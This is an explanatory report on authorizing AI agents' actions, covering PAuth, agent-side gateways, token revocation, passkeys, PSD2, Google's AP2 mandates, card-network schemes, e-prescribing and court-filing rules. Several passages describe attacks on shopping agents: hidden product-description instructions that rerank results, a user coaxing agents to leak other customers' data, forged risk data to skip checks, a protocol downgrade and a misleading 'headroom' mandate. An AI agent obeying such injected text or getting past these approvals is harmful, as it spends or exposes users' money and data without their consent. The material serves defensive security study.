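PAuth stopped all 634. It let the agent finish 71 of the 100 tasks, as originally worded, without interrupting the user. The other 29 were vague or referred to information elsewhere, such as instructions in a file. After the researchers rewrote those tasks with the missing details, the agent could finish all 100 without interrupting the user. Without PAuth, a user who wanted the same protection would have had to check each call by hand, and 26 of the tasks needed at least five calls.

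"Stopped" means the service asked the user before acting. The tests therefore measured whether PAuth prompts the user at the right time. They did not measure whether a tired user would then refuse to send $301.

Once a service has the correct slice, software compares each call with it exactly, so a changed amount can't get through. This makes the perfect score less surprising. The uncertainty lies in translating the user's words into a slice. Two of the researchers read the slices for all 100 tasks and found no mistakes, and four language models correctly translated every task they tried. But these tasks were mostly clear and self-contained, unlike many real instructions.

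The paper argues that a translation error will usually cause an unnecessary question, because a wrong slice is unlikely to match a wrong call by chance. This is convincing for an attacker's call but less so for an honest misunderstanding, since the agent and the service may use similar language models that misread a sentence in the same way. The service would then accept the mistaken order without asking anyone.

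### What other services would have to adopt

Chase can't run the example alone, because Citi has to sign the balance and Chase needs Citi's public key to check it. Both banks have to add the PAuth software to their Model Context Protocol servers and give it a language model. Translating a task cost between $0.002 and $0.038 in the tests, and each service involved pays this separately. The banks' existing tools and the agents don't need to change. Services can join one at a time, but until Citi does, Chase has no signed balance to check and would have to ask the user.

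For less sensitive websites, Sharma and colleagues suggest a trusted intermediary that holds the site's OAuth tokens and runs the checks for the site. This is easier to deploy, but anyone who compromises the intermediary can bypass the checks.

PAuth also assumes that the user sees the true text of the task and reads it carefully before signing, and that each service reports its own data honestly.

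Every service involved in a task receives its full text, and this loss of privacy could discourage some users. If a patient asks an agent to reorder antidepressants when the bank balance is above $200, the bank learns about the antidepressants. In the version that Sharma and colleagues tested, the software sent each task to every connected service, even those the task didn't involve. They argue that services can't check an agent against a task they haven't seen, and that each service receives only the values it needs from the others. Even so, Chase learns the user's exact Citi balance to approve a $300 payment.

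### A gateway run by the agent's deployer

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) puts the check on the agent's side. Suppose a clinic uses an agent to order supplies. The clinic runs a gateway on a machine that the agent can't control, and each staff member has a secret key. When a nurse sends the agent an instruction, the nurse's software uses that key to compute a code from the message, the time and a single-use number, and attaches the code to the message. Before the agent can use a tool, the gateway checks who sent the latest verified message and applies that person's rules, which can limit recipients, web addresses and the number of tool calls. An email that falsely claims to come from the clinic's owner has no valid code, so it can't give the agent the owner's powers.

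Kodathala tried eight attacks on 15 language models. The models that completed the full evaluation refused on their own 38% to 100% of the time. With the gateway in place, none of the attacks succeeded. In a separate banking test, the gateway blocked all seven calls that attackers had induced, but also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient.

The gateway checks a call against standing rules, whereas PAuth checks it against one particular task. If the clinic lets a nurse order up to $500 of supplies and a malicious web page hijacks the agent during the nurse's session, the gateway would still allow the agent to order $499 of the wrong things. An agent that keeps its own built-in tools can also bypass the gateway, as happened when Kodathala tested two agent systems without disabling those tools. The clinic has good reason to run a gateway, but the pharmacy can't see whether the clinic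 ran one, so it still has to make its own checks.

### How quickly a withdrawal takes effect

A patient who no longer trusts an agent can withdraw consent on the pharmacy's website. The authorization server then stops renewing the agent's access, but tokens it has already issued may still work.

Suppose tokens last ten minutes and the pharmacy's ordering system locally checks only their signature, scope and expiry time. The agent gets a new token at 10:00 and the patient withdraws consent a few seconds later. The withdrawal doesn't change the token, so the ordering system accepts it until 10:10. An agent that places one order a minute can place about ten more orders in that time. If the withdrawal comes at a random point in the token's life, the agent can place about five more on average.

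The pharmacy can shorten the delay by issuing tokens that expire sooner. It can also have the ordering system check with the authorization server whether a token is still valid, which OAuth calls introspection. Both options increase the load on the authorization server. The table is based on 1,000 active agents, each sending 20 requests a minute, one of which is an order.

| Method | Orders possible after withdrawal | Messages to the authorization server per minute |
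|---|---|---|
| 60-minute tokens, checked locally | About 60 | 17 |
| 10-minute tokens, checked locally | About 10 | 100 |
| 1-minute tokens, checked locally | About 1 | 1,000 |
| 10-minute tokens, with a query for each order | None | 1,100 |
| 10-minute tokens, with a query for every request | None | 20,100 |

The fourth method is a sensible choice for the pharmacy. The agent might still read the order history for up to ten minutes, but it couldn't buy anything. If a leaked history would do more harm than a mistaken order, the pharmacy should query the server for both reads and purchases.

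Asking the issuer has other drawbacks. If the authorization server goes down, the pharmacy has to refuse orders from agents or accept tokens it can't confirm. If the pharmacy saves time by reusing each answer for a minute, a revoked token can again keep working for up to a minute. When another company issues the tokens, that company also learns when and where the agent uses them. The Decentralized Identity Foundation requires that users be able to revoke a delegation, but it makes an exception for network failures, since no system can act on a revocation it hasn't received.

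The pharmacy must cancel the refresh token at the same time, or the agent could use it to obtain new access tokens indefinitely. Cancelling tokens doesn't cancel orders that the agent has already placed. The pharmacy holds vitamin orders until the patient approves them, so the patient would receive ten unwanted messages about the extra orders but no parcels. A shop that normally ships immediately could hold agents' orders for as long as its access tokens last.

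### Cloudflare's proposal for shared agents

Many agents still log in through ordinary websites without presenting a token of their own. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) argues that when a hosted agent does this, the website sees an intermediary instead of the user. The post lists 14 problems that agents cause for websites, such as disputed purchases, and Rijo describes it in detail.

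The proposal rests on what Cloudflare calls the Intermediation Principle, under which the relationship between a user and a site, and each party's responsibility for security, "must be upheld regardless of intermediation". A user who repeatedly makes false refund claims should be as accountable through an agent as in person, and a loyal customer should still get a loyalty discount when using an agent. The agent and its operator must be accountable too, because an agent can work around the clock and do many things at once, which no person could.

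Cloudflare also sets out a four-level scale of user identity. Such a scale would be useful to the pharmacy, which can serve a product page without knowing anything about the user but must know exactly which patient's order history to open. Cloudflare's coalition for turning the proposal into open standards is called Trusted Agent Delegation.

In the meantime, Cloudflare offers a tool called the Hashed User ID. When somebody logs in to a customer's website, Cloudflare computes an identifier from the username they enter. The same username always produces the same identifier on one site but a different one on another. According to Lee, Cloudflare doesn't log or store the username itself.

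Suppose 500 of the pharmacy's patients use one hosted agent, and one patient keeps ordering goods and then disputing the charges. If the pharmacy blocks the agent, the other 499 lose access. With the Hashed User ID, the pharmacy can block only that patient's account, even if the requests come from a different network address each time.

The tool does less than this example suggests, because the pharmacy already knows which account placed each order and could suspend it without Cloudflare's help. Cloudflare's version is mainly more convenient, because it can stop the requests before they reach the pharmacy's server and show the account's activity alongside other warning signs. Cloudflare's *Follow the thread* (2026) announced a dashboard for such investigations in October, a month before the proposal about agents.

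The identifier also can't distinguish between people who use the same login, so a thief with a patient's password has the same identifier as the patient. An agent that reads product pages without logging in has no identifier. An abusive patient can open a new account, although Lee argues that repeatedly creating credible accounts takes more effort than changing network addresses. Lee suggests looking for users who log in from an unusual country, but this may wrongly flag a British patient whose hosted agent runs in an American data centre.

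### Privacy and Cloudflare's interest

The Hashed User ID hides usernames but still lets a site build a history of each user. Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection* explains that a site can see the network addresses, locations, devices, browsers and latest activity associated with each identifier. A site can also have Cloudflare attach this data to the requests it passes on, so the pharmacy could match an identifier to a named patient. Patients have no say in this because the site's owner switches the feature on.

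Using a separate identifier for each site protects users, since the pharmacy and a newspaper can't compare identifiers to find a user they share. It offers less protection against Cloudflare, which processes the username at both sites. Cloudflare says more than 20% of websites use its network, according to PPC Land, so users have to trust the company to keep their activity on those sites separate.

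Cloudflare sells tools for managing agents, so it has a commercial reason to describe them as a problem that websites can't solve alone. The Hashed User ID is free for now, but only for large customers that already pay for Cloudflare's bot management. ID Tech Wire's *Cloudflare introduces wallet handles for AI agent identity and payments* (2026) reports that the company's agent wallets will let a user limit which merchants each agent can pay and how much it can spend at once. Cloudflare would then enforce some users' limits on their agents as well as many websites' rules for admitting agents.

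Cloudflare needs better evidence for its claim that sites will no longer be able to block intermediaries once most traffic comes from agents. Rijo notes that Cloudflare's post gives no figure for agents' current share of traffic and no date for when they might become the majority.

The Intermediation Principle doesn't depend on that forecast. Even if agents make up 1% of its visitors, the pharmacy owes a patient the same care whether the patient arrives in person or through an agent. The pharmacy can also act on the principle without Cloudflare. If an agent uses the pharmacy's programming interface, a token that names both patient and agent already lets the pharmacy refuse one patient's agent and serve the other 499.

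## Requiring the person's own approval of a transaction

A token with the scope `orders:create` lets an agent place any order, including one the patient doesn't want. For some actions, the pharmacy should therefore ask the patient directly for approval, through a channel the agent can't operate alone.

### When to ask

The simplest way to decide which purchases need the person's approval is by size. The pharmacy in this example asks the person to approve every purchase an agent makes, but a busier shop might ask only about orders over $100. The shop would have to add up recent orders, or a hijacked agent could split a $400 purchase into ten purchases of $40.

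Changes to account security need approval even though they involve no money. An agent that can replace the patient's email address can have the next password-reset link sent to a stranger. If it can register a new phone for approvals, it can approve its own orders from then on. The pharmacy should send the request to approve a new phone to the old phone.

A service should also ask the person before doing anything that can't be undone. The pharmacy can cancel a vitamin order until the parcel leaves, so a short delay before shipping gives some of the protection that asking would. It can't recall an order history that it has sent to an insurer, and a bank often can't recall a transfer. American rules already require the doctor to sign an electronic prescription for the controlled drug with two separate proofs of identity.

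### How a passkey works

Many services ask for approval by sending a code in a text message or email. This is a weak check on an agent, because the agent may be able to read the patient's email, and a patient in a hurry may paste the code into the chat. With a passkey, there is no code to paste. A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that the patient's device creates for one website. The pharmacy stores the public key, and the private key stays in the patient's phone, laptop or password manager.

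1. The pharmacy's server creates a random number, the challenge, and stores it with the order.
2. The browser passes the challenge to the authenticator, the device or program that holds the passkey, along with the address of the site that is asking.
3. The authenticator looks for a passkey for that address. A fake site at a similar address gets no answer, because the patient never created a passkey for it.
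4. The patient touches a fingerprint sensor, looks at the camera or enters a PIN. The device checks this itself and sends neither the fingerprint nor the PIN to the pharmacy.
5. The authenticator signs the challenge, the site's address and two yes-or-no flags.
6. The pharmacy checks all of these and releases the order.

The user-presence flag means somebody interacted with the authenticator, for example by tapping a security key, but it doesn't show who. The user-verification flag means the authenticator also checked a fingerprint, face or PIN. The pharmacy must explicitly require user verification for an approval, because the web standard's default setting lets a device skip the check.

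An agent that controls a browser tab can click "Approve" on the pharmacy's page, but the operating system normally shows the fingerprint prompt outside the page, and the agent can't provide a fingerprint. A hosted agent's browser runs on a remote machine and doesn't hold the patient's passkey. The patient can't get around this by scanning a QR code from the remote screen, because the phone has to be within Bluetooth range of the machine that shows the code.

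An agent can sometimes get past these obstacles. If it controls the whole computer and has learned the PIN, it can type it. Developers also use virtual authenticators, which are test programs that can report a successful user verification with nobody there. A dishonest agent could use one against the pharmacy if it had already registered it on the account, which is another reason to guard the security settings.

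Another limitation of passkeys is that the prompt usually names the website but not the order's contents or total. An agent that controls the page could therefore display $40 while the pharmacy's server holds an order for $400. The pharmacy can avoid this by sending the approval request to its own app on the patient's phone, which shows the total from the server. It can also use Secure Payment Confirmation, a web standard in which the browser displays the payee and the amount, and the passkey signs both.

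### The European rule on amount and payee

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) already requires payment companies to apply a similar check, called strong customer authentication, to many online payments. The payer must supply independent proofs from two of three categories: something they know, something they have and something they are. A passkey on a phone can supply both proofs, the phone itself and the payer's fingerprint.

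For remote payments, the rules add dynamic linking. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and the approval must produce an authentication code that is specific to both. If either one changes, the code becomes invalid. A bank could compute the code like this, where the key is a secret shared by the bank and the patient's device:

```
code = MAC(key, "40.00 EUR | Example Pharmacy | 83716")
```

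A MAC (message authentication code) works like a digest, but computing it requires the secret key. The last number can be used only once. If an attacker raises the total to €400, the bank computes a different code from the one the patient's device sent, so it refuses the payment.

PSD2's rules allow exceptions to authentication, including for many payments of up to €30 and for later payments in a series with the same amount and payee. Permission to spend "up to €60" fits the rules badly, because nobody knows the exact amount when the patient gives it. When a merchant starts payments under an earlier agreement, the customer authenticates at the outset, but it is unclear whether a purchase by the customer's own agent counts as one of these payments.

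### Google's signed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) puts the person's approval into signed records. Google released it in 2025, and version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases made while the user is away. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, whose working groups are continuing to develop it.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles. In the vitamin order, the shopping agent fills the basket and the pharmacy is the merchant. A credential provider, such as a wallet company, releases the means of payment, and a payment processor collects the money. The fifth role is the trusted surface, a screen that shows the patient what they are approving. The trusted surface must not use a language model, and every role must run its checks in deterministic code.

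When the patient is present, the pharmacy signs the basket and its price. The agent then prepares two mandates and passes them to the trusted surface. The Checkout Mandate covers what the patient is buying, the Payment Mandate covers the payment, and both contain a digest of the signed basket.

| Record | Who signs it | Who verifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Basket and price | The pharmacy | The pharmacy, when the basket comes back with the Checkout Mandate |
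| Checkout Mandate | The patient, or a trusted agent provider for the patient | The pharmacy |
| Payment Mandate | The patient, or a trusted agent provider for the patient | The credential provider and, where relevant, the card network and payment processor |
| Receipts | The pharmacy for the order, the payment side for the payment | Anyone who examines a dispute |

The words "or a trusted agent provider" matter because a mandate signed with the patient's own key gives the pharmacy evidence from the patient's device, while a mandate signed with the operator's key leaves it relying on the operator's word that the patient agreed.

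The card issuer, or any other party, can still require a further check such as 3-D Secure, in which the issuer confirms the cardholder's identity. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the cardholder has to complete this check on a trusted surface, not through the agent.

### The $40 order, approved in two ways

Suppose the patient is present and approves two bottles of vitamin D for $40. In simplified form, and following the fields in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the signed record contains this:

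```
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.1",
  "transaction_id": "NivWhuqf...",
  "payee": { "id": "pharmacy-1", "name": "Example Pharmacy" },
  "payment_amount": { "amount": 4000, "currency": "USD" },
  "payment_instrument": { "id": "card-1", "type": "card" }
}
```

The amount is in cents, and `transaction_id` is the digest of the basket. If a hijacked agent replaces the payee, the patient's signature no longer matches and the credential provider refuses. If the agent obtains a new basket with a $400 total, that basket has a different digest, so the pharmacy finds that the Checkout Mandate belongs to another order. A dishonest shop might skip this check, but the payment processor must separately confirm that the payment credential belongs to the same basket.

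Now suppose the patient is going out and tells the agent to reorder the vitamins for up to $60, in case the price has risen. The patient signs an open mandate, which contains limits instead of a final basket:

```
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "USD", "max": 6000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [{ "id": "pharmacy-1",
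                    "name": "Example Pharmacy" }] }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": { ... } },
  "exp": 1796551200
}
```

As in an access token, the `cnf` field ties the permission to the agent's key. The mandate expires after a day. When the agent has filled a basket, it signs the final mandates with its own key and sends them with the patient's open mandates. The agent misreads the order history and chooses a $59 tub of protein powder. The payment passes because the payee is on the list, $59 is below $60 and the agent's signature is genuine.

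| What the agent tries to buy | Patient approved the exact basket | Patient approved up to $60 at this pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| The right vitamins for $40 | Passes | Passes |
| The same vitamins from another shop | Fails | Fails |
| A basket with a $400 total | Fails | Fails |
| The wrong item for $59 | Fails | Passes |

The patient could have prevented the mistake by naming the product. Under AP2, an open Checkout Mandate can also restrict line items, so the pharmacy would have refused anything but vitamin D. If a request doesn't name a specific product, AP2 allows the pharmacy to bring the patient back to confirm.

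An agent could also reuse an open mandate to approve several baskets under one permission. To prevent this, AP2 forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. A hijacked agent won't obey that rule, so the credential provider and the pharmacy need their own record of which mandates the agent has already used.

Developers could also get the units of a spending limit wrong. AP2 defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives the value as 100.50, which looks like dollars. Software that followed the example would treat the patient's limit of 6000 as $6,000 instead of $60.

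### Visa and Mastercard

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol is mainly a way to recognise the agent. It builds on the same signed requests as Web Bot Auth. According to VentureBeat, the shop or its network provider checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents. Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* says the agent can send its intention to look at or buy a product, data that shows whether the shop already knows the customer, and optional payment details. Visa describes further signatures for the customer and payment data.

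The pharmacy can keep these signatures as evidence that an approved agent said it wanted to buy vitamins. This is weaker evidence than a record of the basket the patient approved, so the pharmacy needs to get that approval from another source. Visa is also developing wallets for agents. In November 2026 it launched a new version of one, Visa CLI (PYMNTS, *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents*, 2026).

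Mastercard Agent Pay admits only verified agents and gives them agentic tokens, which replace the card number and can carry limits on each transaction. Mastercard also tells the shop about the purchase, including the basket, the spending limit and how long the permission is valid.

In March 2026, Mastercard and Google introduced Verifiable Intent, a format for signed approvals that works with AP2. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, announced that Mastercard would build it into Agent Pay. The specification, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), is a draft numbered 0.1. It uses up to three layers of signatures:

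| Layer | Who signs | What it contains | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential provider | The user's identity, the last four digits of the card and the public key of the user's device | About a year |
| 2 | User's device | The final purchase, or limits and the agent's public key | About 15 minutes for a final purchase, or 24 hours to 30 days for limits |
| 3, for purchases in the user's absence | Agent | The final payment for the card network and the final basket for the shop | About 5 minutes |

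A verifier can trace the keys from the agent's signature back to the user's device and then to the credential provider. It can enforce the amount, the payee and the merchant, but the product's name, brand, colour and size are only informational. A mandate that only describes the vitamins in words would therefore let the $59 protein powder through here too.

Neither the pharmacy nor the card issuer can enforce a running total if each sees only part of the spending. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent with $300 a month for groceries. If its first three purchases cost $70, $90 and $100, a fourth for $50 would exceed the limit, even if the credential was valid and the shop did nothing wrong. On September 1, EMVCo (2026), the card industry's technical standards body, published a draft framework in which the parties could look up such a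 permission in a shared service. This would solve the problem of tracking the total, but the service would also hold a record of what people asked their agents to buy.

The different schemes may become easier to combine. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the three companies are trying to simplify agent payments across their protocols.

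### What the security tests found

Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, attacked an agent they had built on the first version of AP2 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked it to find basketball shoes for outdoor use. In ten runs without an attack, it never put an irrelevant product first. In ten more runs, a merchant's product description contained a hidden instruction to rank that product first, and the agent did so every time. In six of those runs, the result clearly contradicted the user's request.

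The attack happened before anyone signed, so the signatures were all valid. But the test measured ranking, and a user would still have seen the shoes before paying. Many people would notice the wrong brand, though fewer would notice that a better pair was missing from the list.

In a second attack, a malicious user tried to persuade the agents to reveal other customers' data and succeeded in two of ten runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%, and newer models may resist better. The weakness is that a language model was helping to decide whose data to release. Ordinary code should make that decision based on the customer's login.

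*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) examines version 0.2 more broadly. It catalogues 48 threats and rates eight as high risk in at least one type of deployment. Eight outside experts scored a sample of the threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same severity band. The team demonstrated all eight high-risk threats through five attacks on its own test system, because no complete public deployment existed.

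In one demonstration, a thief with a stolen card number exploited the risk data that AP2 lets a payment carry. Google's sample code allowed the shopping agent to write this data, so the thief's agent reported a low risk score and falsely claimed that the cardholder had already passed an extra check. The payment processor accepted the claim and skipped the check. Aviv and colleagues recommend accepting risk data only if an authorised source, such as the trusted surface, has signed it.

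Another attack made an agent fall back to version 0.1 of the protocol, which lacks the newer protection against reused mandates. The attacker advertised a shop whose protocol address had the digit 1 in place of a letter l, and the agent, which compared addresses loosely, accepted it.

Each of the five attacks depended on a particular mistake in a deployment that the researchers had built themselves, so the attacks show what can go wrong but not how often it will.

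### When the summary misleads

In the attack most relevant to approval, a user wants a camera for no more than $50. The agent's maker has changed the instructions of a component that compares proposed mandates with the user's request, so that it tolerates differences that seem justified. A merchant writes on a product page that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom" and that the checkout will settle who receives the money. The merchant's price tool then returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee.

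The agent turns this request into a mandate with an $80 ceiling and no limit on who may be paid. The approval screen shows an expected price of $50 and describes the other $30 as headroom. The user sees no warning and approves. The merchant later charges $80 for the same camera, and every signature is valid.

Aviv and colleagues propose that the trusted surface show the exact maximum amount and state clearly when the mandate doesn't restrict the payee. It should reject a maximum above the user's limit and sign only the data it has displayed. A merchant's text may include a price but should never be used to justify raising a ceiling. A fixed rule outside the language model should determine when to alert the user.

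These are good remedies, but if the agent supplies the user's limit to the trusted surface, a hijacked agent can falsely report it as $80. The user should type the limit into the trusted surface instead, which takes only a few seconds. When the patient is present for the purchase, the pharmacy can do better by showing its own checkout page. AP2 notes that an ordinary checkout between the merchant and the trusted surface can often replace the agent's part in the approval.

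### When people approve by habit

An accurate approval screen doesn't help a patient who no longer reads it. Attackers have already exploited this with login requests. In 2022, someone who had an Uber contractor's password sent repeated requests to the contractor's phone. The contractor refused at first but eventually accepted one.

The pharmacy can make the problem worse by asking too often. Suppose agents place 1,000 orders, of which 10 are wrong. If the pharmacy asks about every order, and patients get so used to the requests that they read only 30% of them, they catch three of the wrong orders. If it instead asks only about the 200 orders with a new product, a new address or an unusual total, and these include eight of the wrong orders, patients who read 80% of the requests catch about six. The numbers are invented, but they show how a service could catch more errors with a fifth of the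 requests.

For the other 800 orders, the pharmacy could rely on a narrow advance approval, such as one for sending the same vitamins to the same address for up to $45 a month. The patient gives this approval once, with a passkey, and gets a message with a cancel button before each parcel ships.

Requiring more effort from the person can also help when the stakes are high. After attacks like the one on Uber, Microsoft began requiring people to copy a number from the login screen into their phone. The pharmacy's app could ask the patient to type the total of a large order before the fingerprint check. Someone who expects to pay $40 would probably notice that they were typing 400. If small orders required this too, patients would soon do it without thinking, or shop elsewhere.

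### Who pays for a mistaken purchase

The mandates provide evidence in a dispute, but they don't determine who bears the loss. AP2 and Mastercard's draft both leave dispute resolution out of scope, and Mastercard's draft also disclaims any compliance with PSD2. In an AP2 dispute, the agent or the pharmacy can produce the Checkout Mandate and its receipt, and the credential provider, the card network or the payment processor can produce the payment records. The common digest links the two sets of records and shows which basket the payment was for.

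Under existing law, liability for a payment depends mostly on whether the customer authorised it. US federal law limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Unauthorised use means use by someone who has no actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder gets no benefit. For debit cards, the limit is $50 if the customer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of the loss or theft, and can rise to $500 or more after that.

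The $59 protein powder probably falls outside this protection. The patient authorized the agent to spend up to $60 at the pharmacy, and the agent stayed within that limit. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. The card networks let customers dispute charges for goods that never arrived or didn't match their description, but the pharmacy sent what the agent ordered. The patient therefore bears the loss unless the pharmacy accepts a return or the operator promised compensation in its terms.

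A $400 charge under the same mandate is different because the patient never authorized it, as the signed limit proves. The bank would normally refund the patient and could then try to recover the money from the shop. The shop usually bears the loss in an online fraud dispute, but a successful 3-D Secure check normally moves the loss to the card's issuer.

Prompt injection is harder to classify. If a web page tricks the agent into spending $59 on a stranger's order, the patient's credential is valid and the payment is within the patient's limit, but the instruction came from a criminal. The patient can argue that the criminal had no authority. The bank can reply that the patient chose to give the agent access, and that American debit rules don't count many payments as unauthorized if the customer gave the card to the person who made them. Those rules were written for people, and it isn't settled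 how they apply to hijacked software.

European customers have somewhat more protection. Under PSD2, the payment company must refund an unauthorised payment, and a record that somebody used the card or app doesn't by itself prove that the customer authorised it. If the company didn't require strong customer authentication, the customer generally bears no loss unless they acted fraudulently. Customers also have eight weeks to reclaim a payment taken through a merchant if their approval gave no exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected.

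That last rule wouldn't help with the protein powder, since $59 is within the limit the patient set. But a patient in the EU could probably return the tub, because consumers there can usually return online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. Buyers can lose this right if they break the seal on a product that shops can't take back once opened for health reasons, so the patient should check the parcel before opening the tub.

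## Reserving acts for licensed professionals and verified people

A patient can approve a $40 vitamin order with a fingerprint, but that approval can't make a prescription valid. Before the pharmacy supplies a controlled drug, it needs to know who the prescriber is, whether their licence is valid today, whether it covers this act, and whether they approved this particular prescription. The first check catches a thief using a real doctor's name, the second a suspended doctor who is still prescribing, the third a vet with a valid licence prescribing for a human, and the fourth an agent sending a prescription in the name of a licensed doctor who has never seen it.

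The American rules on prescribing controlled drugs electronically deal with all four. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) enforces them, and eCFR's *Electronic Prescriptions* (2010) sets them out as part of 21 CFR Part 1311. They long predate today's AI agents, but they already let an assistant prepare a prescription while allowing only the practitioner to sign it.

### How a doctor gets permission to sign

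A doctor normally needs a state licence to practise and a DEA registration to prescribe controlled drugs. The doctor then applies for a signing credential from a company that the federal government has approved to check identities. DEA's *Electronic Prescriptions for Controlled Substances (EPCS) Q&A* calls this check critical because only someone whose identity the company has confirmed may receive the credential. The company must issue it through two channels, such as email and post, so that a thief who controls the doctor's email account can't collect all of it.

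A hospital can check its own doctors instead. Its credentialing office compares each doctor with a government photo ID and confirms that the doctor's authority to practise and prescribe is current. A separate department or an outside company then issues the credential.

The credential doesn't work until two people switch on the doctor's signing permission in the prescribing software. In a small practice, one person enters the permission and another, who must hold a DEA registration, confirms it with their own two-factor credential. In a hospital, the credentialing office sends an approved list to a separate department, where one person enters the permissions and a second activates them. An agent that took over one administrator's account therefore couldn't add a new prescriber.

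### What an agent may prepare and what the doctor must do

Suppose a doctor asks an AI agent to prepare a prescription for 30 tablets of zolpidem, a sleeping pill that is a controlled drug.

1. The agent enters the patient, drug, strength, quantity and directions. The rules let a practitioner's "agent" do this, probably with a nurse or receptionist in mind, and they hold the practitioner responsible for any mistakes.
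2. The prescribing software shows the doctor all these details, along with the date, the number of refills and the doctor's own name, address and DEA number.
3. The doctor marks the prescription as ready to sign. If anyone then changes those details, the doctor has to review it again.
4. While the details remain on the screen, the software warns that completing the next step legally signs the prescription, and that only the named practitioner may complete it.
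5. The doctor supplies two of three proofs: something only the doctor knows, a biometric such as a fingerprint, or a device separate from the computer.
6. The software digitally signs the record and sends it to the pharmacy. Any later change to the required information cancels the prescription.

The AI agent may do the first step, but the doctor must review and sign. If the doctor uses a password and a separate device, an agent that controls the doctor's laptop might learn the password, but it can't press a button on a key fob in the doctor's pocket. The doctor may not share the password or lend anyone the device, and can lose the DEA registration for failing to protect them.

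These rules also make it harder for doctors to approve prescriptions out of habit. A doctor can sign several prescriptions with one two-factor check only if they are all for the same patient and the doctor has marked each one as ready. If an agent prepares zolpidem prescriptions for 40 patients overnight, the doctor has to sign 40 times. A tired doctor may still sign some without reading them. The software must also give the doctor a monthly log of the controlled drugs prescribed in their name. A doctor who finds a prescription they didn't sign has one business day to report it to the DEA.

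The screen is a weaker point, because an agent that controls the browser tab could show a doctor a false quantity or a patient a false total. An auditor or certifier must examine the prescribing software before anyone uses it for controlled drugs, and at least every two years after that, but the examination wouldn't cover an agent the doctor later adds to the browser. A medical practice can avoid the problem by giving the agent an interface that only creates drafts and keeping the agent out of the window where the doctor signs.

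### What the pharmacy checks

The pharmacy's evidence depends on how the doctor signed the prescription. Some doctors sign with their own private key. If the prescription arrives with that signature, the pharmacy's software verifies it and checks a revocation list, which shows the certificates the issuer has cancelled.

If the prescribing software made the signature, the pharmacy may receive only a data field indicating that the doctor signed. Anyone who could send the pharmacy a message could set that field to "yes", so the pharmacy has to know that the message came from approved prescribing software through a trusted network. Either the last intermediary or the pharmacy's own software then signs the record on arrival, so that any later change can be detected.

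This is why the pharmacy refuses prescriptions on its public website, even those with the right name and DEA number. The number appears on every controlled-drug prescription the doctor writes, so knowing it does little to prove that the sender is the doctor. The separate interface should accept a controlled-drug prescription only from the prescribing software, after the doctor has signed it.

The pharmacist must still judge whether the prescription has a legitimate medical purpose, because a valid signature doesn't establish one. For example, if five doctors prescribe the same sleeping pill to one patient in a week, all five signatures may be valid.

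### Court filings and the lawyer's login

American federal courts accept weaker evidence of a professional's approval. Lawyers file documents through a system called CM/ECF. Under Civil Rule 5, a filing counts as a person's signature if it is made through their account, they authorised it and their name is in the signature block. *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (Judicial Conference of the United States, 2026) would keep that wording. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California presumes that the e-filer, not an assistant or agent, signed the document.

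The filing system can check the account and a clerk can read the name, but neither check shows whether the lawyer authorised the filing. Suppose a lawyer gives an agent the login and tells it to file a motion on Friday, after a final review. The agent misreads the instruction and files Thursday's draft, which cites a case that doesn't exist. The filing passes both checks because the account and name are correct. The lawyer can argue that nobody authorised it, but will have to explain why an agent had the login.

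| | Controlled-drug prescription | Federal court filing |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the credential | Only the practitioner | The rule requires the account holder's authorisation, whoever operates the account |
| When the system asks for a second factor | When the practitioner signs | When the user logs in |
| What the person must see | The full details and a warning that this is a legal signature | The signature rule requires no particular screen |
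| What the recipient can check | A signature, or a field set by audited software | The account and the signature block |

The courts have made their logins harder to steal. All CM/ECF users had to enrol in multifactor authentication by December 31, 2025, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas' *Multifactor Authentication for CM/ECF and PACER Users Enrollment Starting May 11, 2025* (2025). The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of Louisiana explains that this protects against attacks that steal passwords. A lawyer can still share the login deliberately, and Proceed's *Pacer Protect* offers law firms a shared second factor so that several people can file.

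Some places have long allowed lawyers to share a filing login. Ezel's *The Florida Bar Ethics Opinions* summarises a 2013 opinion that lets a lawyer give a trusted paralegal the login to the state's filing portal. A firm might treat an AI agent as another assistant and share the login with it too, but the agent may file a motion that still has "CHECK THIS" in the margin, when a paralegal may notice the note and call the lawyer.

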